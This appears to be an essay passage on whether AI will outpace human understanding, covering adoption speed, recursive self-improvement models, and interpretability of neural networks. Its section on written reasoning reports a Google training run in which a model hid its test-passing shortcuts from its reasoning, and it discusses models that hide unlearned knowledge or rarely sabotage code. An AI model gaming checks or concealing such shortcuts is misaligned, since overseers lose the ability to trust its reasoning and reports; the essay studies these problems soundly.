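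This reply works best for effects that require an organisation to change. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in a 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They treat such misuse as a separate problem, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their timescale of decades therefore applies mainly to AI's effects on the economy. Cotra similarly argues that AI will replace every last job only when even the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt it, but that the first explosive consequence needs to happen in only one place.

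### AI that does the work of adoption

An AI agent might be able to study a firm's records, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems and propose a new division of labour, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. The blogger theahura, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), sees no reason why AI could not do any task a person can, including managing other AI systems. If a model lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

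Recordings might well capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow AI down. But they argue that other limits come from what people allow. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society shouldn't, and a more intelligent system would still need permission.

Competition can change what people allow AI to do, though. Cotra describes a future in which people remain chief executives on paper but let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. Narayanan thinks companies are heading in that direction, and compares AI to the internet, which no company could now compete without, but he expects the change to take decades. A new company might move faster than an old one, since it has no old routines to dismantle. AI that helps companies adopt it could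 therefore shorten the delay considerably in ordinary business, but much less in medicine or the courts.

Companies still put a lot of human effort into AI adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not explained how much work went into it. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help.

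### AI that stays in the laboratory

Cotra's main worry is that AI companies will use their systems mostly to develop better AI, and sell just enough products to keep going. The rest of the world would then see little change until the companies deployed a far more capable system there. The stages after invention would still exist, but people would have had no practice with intermediate versions.

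Narayanan thinks this unlikely because AI systems need to learn from real use, and notes that companies have had to put more effort into products than they wanted to. But by Narayanan's account, learning from use is slow where data is hard to collect and mistakes have serious consequences. Both problems seem smaller in AI research than in driving. A failed experiment usually wastes computing time, and the laboratory gets its results without waiting for customers. The argument about learning from use is therefore weakest for AI research, the one use of AI that could speed up invention.

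Kapoor and Narayanan have another reply that does not depend on feedback. They argue that even an AI system that improved its own design could not remove outside obstacles, such as regulation and the time it takes to reorganise a business. If they are right, advances would still reach the economy gradually, and people outside the laboratory would fall further behind what had been built inside it.

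### What would change their minds

Narayanan names several observations that would count against a speed limit on AI development. One is an AI system that learns from games and simulations and then does well at open-ended tasks in the real world. Another is an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that worked without special preparation would be "a big shift". Narayanan also says he would substantially change his views on much of the disagreement with Cotra if there were evidence from inside AI companies that staff were letting AI systems lead teams and spend significant sums of money.

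A new model with better test scores is not on this list. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about what happens after invention. This position is consistent, but it also means that several years of very rapid technical progress would not count against it by itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan make one large exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In 2025 they wrote that they did not expect this to lead to superintelligence, but that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement, and probably completely wrong rather than slightly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and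 until" there is a break with the past of the kind recursive self-improvement could cause. He added that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

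## The argument from AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement could also weaken the usability argument, because if AI systems build their successors, the techniques involved may not need to be usable by people.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
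2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now usually means self-improvement in which each gain makes the next come sooner. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

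Step 4 needs a reason to think the machine could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can build. The machine can design a better one than people can, so it can design one better than itself.

Good thought that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thinking, to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would then design the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" So in Good's account, people need some understanding to start the process, but nothing guarantees that they will understand the later machines.

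### What Vinge and Chalmers added

Vinge added that each round would take less time than the one before, and that people would lose control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also thought that no government could stop the process, because a country that banned it would only let another country get there first. But he described one way the process could fail. If people never managed to automate design work, hardware would stop improving, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

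Chalmers divided the argument into premises that an opponent can dispute separately. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person, which Chalmers calls AI+, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that AI++ will follow soon after that, exceeding the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

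The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the gains may shrink with each generation and never add up to an explosion. For example, if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, no later system will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

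Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need it to be. Programming ability would be enough, as long as better programmers can create still better ones and other important abilities improve along with it. AI companies are now attempting something close to this version.

### When the user is a machine

Even if a technology has effects only when it is used, the user can be another machine. Suppose an AI system devises a training method with 400 settings that need readjusting every few minutes. No engineer could operate it, so by Buxton's standard it would not exist in human terms. But a second AI system could run it overnight and give the laboratory a better model by morning. What people know how to operate would then no longer limit which techniques get used.

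Good (1962) had already given an example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Intelligent machines would work better together if they could communicate, and they would suggest a method themselves, so people would not need to work one out. Szabo's bottleneck would also matter less, because a message that only a machine will read doesn't have to be readable for people.

Machines have limits as users too. They lose track of long tasks and misuse tools, and a method that no existing system can operate reliably will go unused. But Buxton draws human capacity as a flat line, while machine capacity rises whenever people or other machines build a better machine. People could insist on approving every new method before it is used, but then the speed of their checking would limit progress.

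### A simple model of the feedback

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on two opposing effects. Better software enlarges the research workforce, since halving the computing power a program needs lets twice as many copies run on the same computers. But improvements get harder to find. The two effects together determine *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good.

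Now let the software do all the research, so that doubling its quality doubles the amount of research done each month. To double quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

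| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
| First five doublings | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 12 months each | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years |
| Time until the software is 32 times as good | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

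Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, even the one where progress accelerates. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, but twice as many researchers do the work.

### Estimates of *r*

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration.

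The estimates are very uncertain, however. One of the three 90% intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only one lies entirely above 1. In the simple model, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last if *r* were 0.38, and about two thirds as long if it were 2.71. The estimates may be too high, because computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. They may also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data weak and want experiments.

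Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to work out how fast an explosion might be. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from evidence that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed at its estimated level and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

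For this calculation, Chan and colleagues use a more detailed model with a separate figure for the effect of adding researchers. That figure, taken from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, implies that twice as many researchers working at once produce about 2.6 times as much progress. This is surprising because economists usually assume that doubling the researchers produces less than twice as much, since people duplicate one another's work.

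The model is also little help in predicting how strange the resulting technology would be. In the model's simplest form, better software means more copies of an equally able researcher. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems. Two million researchers would write far more than anyone could read, but a patient reader might be able to follow any one of their papers. This is the kind of singularity Clark described, in which things happen too fast. Vinge's example of the dog requires a gain in ability that estimates of *r* barely measure. However, Ord treats the efficiency model as roughly a lower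 bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easiest discoveries, like the easiest fish, are taken first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also face diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who is working on it.

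That is a good reason to expect each improvement to take more effort, but it doesn't show that progress would slow down, because the workforce would also be growing. Thorstad's other main example, Moore's law, shows the difference. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry's research productivity fell 18-fold. But chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so on average each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. But chips did not do the research or build the factories, so the industry had to keep spending more on both.

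Even if *r* is above 1 now, it may not stay there. Thorstad points out that extrapolating accelerating population growth in a 1960 model led to an infinite world population by 2026. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does. Ord adds that, outside the simplest models, returns over a limited period cannot show whether growth will eventually explode.

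Thorstad also disputes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers relies mainly on one example, in which a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single moment, and an unusually favourable one, because the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. He adds that the difference between Turing and an average person was not obviously small. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

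These objections seem right. Chalmers partly anticipated them by allowing that the thesis only has to hold for certain systems and for perhaps a hundred steps, but one example can't establish a hundred steps. The estimates of *r* are better evidence because they cover years of work by many researchers, but those researchers were human, and the estimates describe only the early part of the curve.

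Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Thorstad takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used, and Ord thinks most measures of AI progress have the same problem.

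### Computing power and time

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If small experiments can show what will work in the largest models, a fixed stock of computers may support very rapid progress. But if experiments have to grow as the largest models do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows which is true.

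Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome such obstacles. They note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. If useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, a discovery that makes both equally efficient lets developers train larger models, which then require larger experiments.

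Even with unlimited computers, each round of AI improving AI takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, and compares the process to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone. With AI, a step may take months, since the main training run of a leading model can last three months or more.

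In the simple model with *r* = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about three and a half years. Ord shows that this is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which seems very unlikely. But progress can still be fast with a minimum generation time. If every doubling in the table's example required a new three-month training run, progress would accelerate until the fifth doubling and then continue at four doublings a year. The software would then get 16 times better every year, compared with twice as good in the first year.

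Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. It might level off well before the theoretical limits of intelligence, for example because training data on some subjects ran out. The middle phase could be fast enough to cause trouble for people trying to keep up.

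### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI, but expects losses at every stage. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, for three reasons.

One reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error score on test text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, which never changed Lambert's job. Another is that thousands of agents cannot work usefully on one problem. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Finally, managers must decide which projects get the computers, and that involves politics.

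The point about 300 tasks assumes that people assign the work, which is becoming less true. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, partly because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

That objection matters a great deal to the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling the researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress. If the extra copies were so alike that doubling their number only doubled progress, and ideas were as hard to find as the estimates imply, *r* would be about 1 and the acceleration would disappear. If the copies duplicated any more of one another's work than that, progress would slow down.

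Recent progress looks faster than linear on the best-known measure, the length of task that AI can complete. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the evaluator METR, according to which this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. Ord warns against reading too much into this measure, because a system that never failed at routine computer work could score infinity on it and still lack a scientist's creativity.

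### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that it is hard to train a machine to produce revolutionary ideas because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance.

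Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher with experience inside a leading company said that people there had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so the reasons participants gave are more informative than the number who held each view.

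In 17 of the interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. One researcher at a leading company suggested that a major milestone would be "if we can't understand how the model works at all".

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for themselves, four expected companies to release them to the public, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. One reason for secrecy was financial. A former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using that computing power itself than by selling it to customers.

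### Products that must still serve people

A defender of the usability argument could accept all this and reply that AI companies eventually have to sell something. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires showing investors growing revenue. Lambert makes the related point that users do not always find a model with a lower error score more productive. On this view, a company would waste computing power if its AI spent years improving scores that no customer cared about.

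The need for usability limits what companies sell, but not how they make it. Customers who want help with a tax return care whether it is correct, how much it costs and how long it takes. Suppose two companies offer equally good help, but one trained its model by methods its engineers can explain, and the other used methods that an AI system devised and nobody has understood. If the second company charges less, most customers will choose it. Pressure to please users can therefore favour methods that people do not understand.

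Customers may not be judging the most advanced system. One researcher expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and use it to train smaller, cheaper models to sell. Customers' preferences would shape the small models directly, but would affect the large one only if the company chose to let them.

The defence also assumes that people will keep choosing the goals. Lambert thinks they will, because companies are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power entirely on their own. But Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong, and that an AI system with the wrong goals could pass those goals on to its successors. Chalmers thought that in a world with AI++, much would depend on the AI's values. If these did not include being useful to customers, the need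 for usability would no longer keep technology within human understanding.

People could also keep control of the goals, and find the technology easy to use, without understanding how it achieves those goals. Vinge imagined machines a thousand times more capable than their owners that would grant every safe wish, and thought that people would then live in "a new universe we never really understood".

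## The argument from machine learning systems nobody can fully explain

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that not even the engineers who built them can fully explain. The engineers know how a neural network's layers are arranged, what data it learned from and how it was trained, but this knowledge is not enough to explain why it gave a particular answer. A technology can therefore be easy to use even when it is poorly understood.

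### Why knowing the training is not enough

Suppose a bank's programmers write a program that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. If a customer complains, a programmer can find the line responsible and explain why it's there. If the bank instead trains a neural network on its past loans, the finished network has no such line, only a huge set of weights that nobody chose.

The network's basic units are neurons, each of which combines many incoming numbers into one, called its activation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. A person could do the arithmetic by hand. For a language model with 7 billion weights, each word would take roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 440 years at one per second.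 The person would get the same word as the computer but would understand no better why the model produced it.

Knowing the training data isn't enough to explain a network's decisions either, because many different sets of weights can fit the same data about equally well. Two networks might agree about every past loan and disagree about the first applicant who earns a living from online videos. The bank's engineers know which answers they rewarded, but not which of the possible methods for producing them the network learned.

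### How opacity differs from complexity

Writers on AI call a system opaque when people can observe its outputs but can't follow the reasons for them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly whatever someone would need to know to see why the result is justified. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which run through far more steps than anyone can check. Because the definition refers to a person and a time, a process that is opaque to a customer may be clear to an engineer, and may become clear to the customer later.

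By this definition a large ordinary program is opaque too, since nobody knows all the millions of lines in a web browser. But programmers usually divide such a program into named parts with separate purposes. When a page loads wrongly, they can trace the fault to one part, read it, and compare what it does with what somebody meant it to do. (Code that AI writes and nobody reads is a newer problem, though somebody could still read it.) Together, the programmers understand the browser fairly well, even though none of them knows all of it. Nobody meant a particular weight in a neural network to do anything specific, so pooling the engineers' knowledge doesn't explain the network.

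Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, attributes the difficulty of explaining neural networks to their lack of internal structure. Engineers normally build systems from modules, so that someone can examine or replace one without knowing the rest. A neural network instead consists of many similar, densely connected units, and usually has far more adjustable parameters than its task requires. Erden calls the result "total incomprehensibility", which now looks too strong because researchers have since made a good deal of progress in understanding individual units.

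### Usable and poorly understood at once

Most ChatGPT users presumably needed no lessons to start using it. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research on language models, introduces them with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A chatbot can therefore be as simple to operate as Buxton wants without people collectively understanding it as they do a car.

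This counts against the further claim that people can operate only what somebody understands, though it doesn't refute Buxton. Defenders of that claim might reply, with some truth, that poor understanding eventually makes a product less usable. According to Anthropic, engineers who can't explain a network find it hard to diagnose its failures, fix them or certify that it is safe. Erden thinks opacity could become a major barrier to using AI for critical tasks.

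For many purposes, though, testing can replace explanation, as it did for some older medicines. A firm that wants a language model to sort its customers' emails can compare 5,000 of the model's decisions with those of its staff, find that 98% match, and start using the model the next day. The test gives little evidence of how the model would sort emails unlike those 5,000, but the firm may never receive many of those.

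### Three trends that could increase opacity

In a *Science* editorial of June 2026, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West describe three trends that bear on how well people will understand AI. One is that AI is starting to design AI. Engineers now know how they trained a network, even if this does not explain its answers. If AI systems choose the architecture, the data and the training method, people could lose that knowledge as well.

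AI systems are also communicating with one another. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle on a price after 2,000 messages. A complete explanation of each agent would not explain the price, which also depends on the messages they exchanged. A patient person can read those messages if they are in English, but the agents might work faster by exchanging long lists of numbers that no person could read.

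Horvitz and West's remaining trend is that AI may come to model people better than people understand AI. A system that can guess what a user wants from half a sentence is easier to use. The same ability could help it produce explanations that the user finds convincing, whether or not they are true. This weakens the hope that demand for usable products will preserve understanding, since making a product more usable in this way also makes its users easier to mislead.

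How far these trends go depends partly on what companies choose. For instance, a company could require its agents to write to one another in plain English and accept that they will work more slowly.

### What researchers can now read inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. For years its main difficulty was that single neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner units, and studied those.

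The results in 2023 were discouraging. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the open language model Qwen3-32B and found that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be concepts that spread during training. One neuron first responded to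 the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the three responses were unrelated.

The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. The 2023 results also come from different models and different tests, so the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a measured improvement.

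A stricter test is whether a short description of a neuron lets somebody predict what it will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), had AI agents experiment on neurons in another open model and describe each one in English. Given only a neuron's description, a separate AI model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject.

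Tigges and colleagues then ran a harder test. They switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and replaced the missing activations with guesses based only on the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron, for example, is active in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in text about a Gospel. The subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

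Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used the standard analysis of the time to find brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against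 rival ones. The repair experiment is reassuring here because a meaningless description would not have helped the model that used it.

### From single neurons to a whole model

Even a correct description of every neuron would leave much to explain, because a model uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that they could discard the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied while the model's error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or fragment of a word, and the largest needed about 286,000.

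If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one line per second would need about 79 hours, or two working weeks, to read the descriptions for a single word. A car has far fewer parts, and engineers can divide the work of understanding it because people designed the brakes and the engine as separate units. A neural network has no ready-made divisions, so it is not obvious what each specialist should study.

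The model may need far fewer than 286,000 neurons to produce a single answer, since that is the number that keeps its predictions accurate in general. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, the connected parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, directly through the network's neurons. These circuits had no more parts than those found with sparse autoencoders, so researchers may not need a second model of this kind to get a manageable explanation.

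Rare behaviour is a more serious problem. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain, and if possible predict, unexpected harmful behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages one in 100,000 of the programs it writes. An analysis that lets the average error rise by 2.9% could discard the neurons responsible for the sabotage without anyone noticing. The blogger adds that outsiders can't tell whether the new methods work on the companies' unpublished models.

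Partial understanding can still reveal things that ordinary testing would miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking computers. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, even though the models did badly when asked about it and so seemed safe. The models' neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in other models. As detectors of harmful text, they generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples.

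### When a readable account stops being true

Reading what a model writes is much easier than studying its neurons. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, and this written reasoning often shows how they reached the answer. But the network produces the reasoning the same way it produces all its other output, so training can change what the reasoning contains without changing what the model does.

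Developers often reward a model for solutions that pass automatic checks, and models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as code that passes the checks without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

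During the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

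The model could have learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a solution that passes the checks gains one point, and mentioning a shortcut loses one. An honest attempt at a hard problem passes 30% of the time, so it scores 0.3 points on average. A shortcut that always passes scores zero if the reasoning mentions it and one if it does not. Among thousands of attempts, a few will take the shortcut and happen not to mention it. Those attempts get the best scores, and training makes similar ones more common.

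A model's written reasoning can also become inaccurate even when nobody penalises it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes reasoning that accompanied high scores during training but serves no purpose for the model. In one example, a model approves or rejects loan applications and must learn by trial and error which decisions earn a reward. Early in training, some attempts happen to combine a particular line of reasoning with the right decision, and training strengthens both. The model may later make the right decision without relying on that reasoning but continue to write it out.

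Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Even at the end of Google's run, it mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. But somebody has to compare it with what the model did. The same problem could affect the explanations companies give their customers. If a company trains a model to give explanations that users rate highly but can't check, the training will favour a clear and convincing explanation over a true one that is hard to follow.

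### Opacity that research might not remove

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. Better tools or more time can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity.

A network with billions of weights, more than anyone can keep in mind, may still be understandable, because most of the weights may not matter individually. Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Whether people can understand a network depends on its behaviour having a summary that is short enough for them to learn and accurate enough to predict what the network will do in new situations.

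An experiment could help settle whether more research would make these models understandable or whether human understanding is the limit. Researchers would give experts the best available explanation of a model, training in any new concepts the explanation uses, and as much help from AI systems as they want. The experts would then predict what the model does in unfamiliar situations, including ones where it fails. If their predictions got steadily better as interpretability improved, more research would probably remove the opacity. If longer explanations kept making a computer's predictions more accurate while the experts' predictions stopped improving for years, that would suggest a limit in human readers.

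Researchers could also compare models of different sizes. If the shortest adequate explanation kept getting longer as models grew, no one could understand a large enough model. The neuron counts for Gemma 3 are some evidence of this growth, but they measure the number of parts involved, and a good summary might not have to list every part.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test the people who decide whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Those people would have to explain the system and the case for its safety, reason about them, make predictions, challenge the case, and revise their views when the evidence changes. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues describe what such tests might look like but have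 not yet tried them.

It matters that people take these tests themselves. In Goodfire's experiments, AI agents wrote the descriptions of neurons and another AI model used them to make predictions. The results show that short, fairly accurate descriptions exist, but not that any person understands the model. If AI systems could predict a network's behaviour from an explanation that no expert could learn to use, that would be the best evidence that the network remains opaque to humans.

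The change since 2023 is a reason not to conclude too soon that a network can never be understood. Some of the neurons that got 0 out of 14 may only have needed better tools. Even a long series of failures would not quite prove that people could never understand a model, since somebody might invent a better method later. But if a full explanation takes five years and the company replaces the model every six months, people will spend those five years using models nobody has fully explained.

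## Can people use what they do not understand?

The need for usability keeps technology within human understanding only if people must understand a technology to use it. Experiments on everyday objects suggest one reason this premise is easy to accept.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, including zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated all 48 items. They next wrote an explanation of how each of four items works, in which each step had to lead to the next. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than before.

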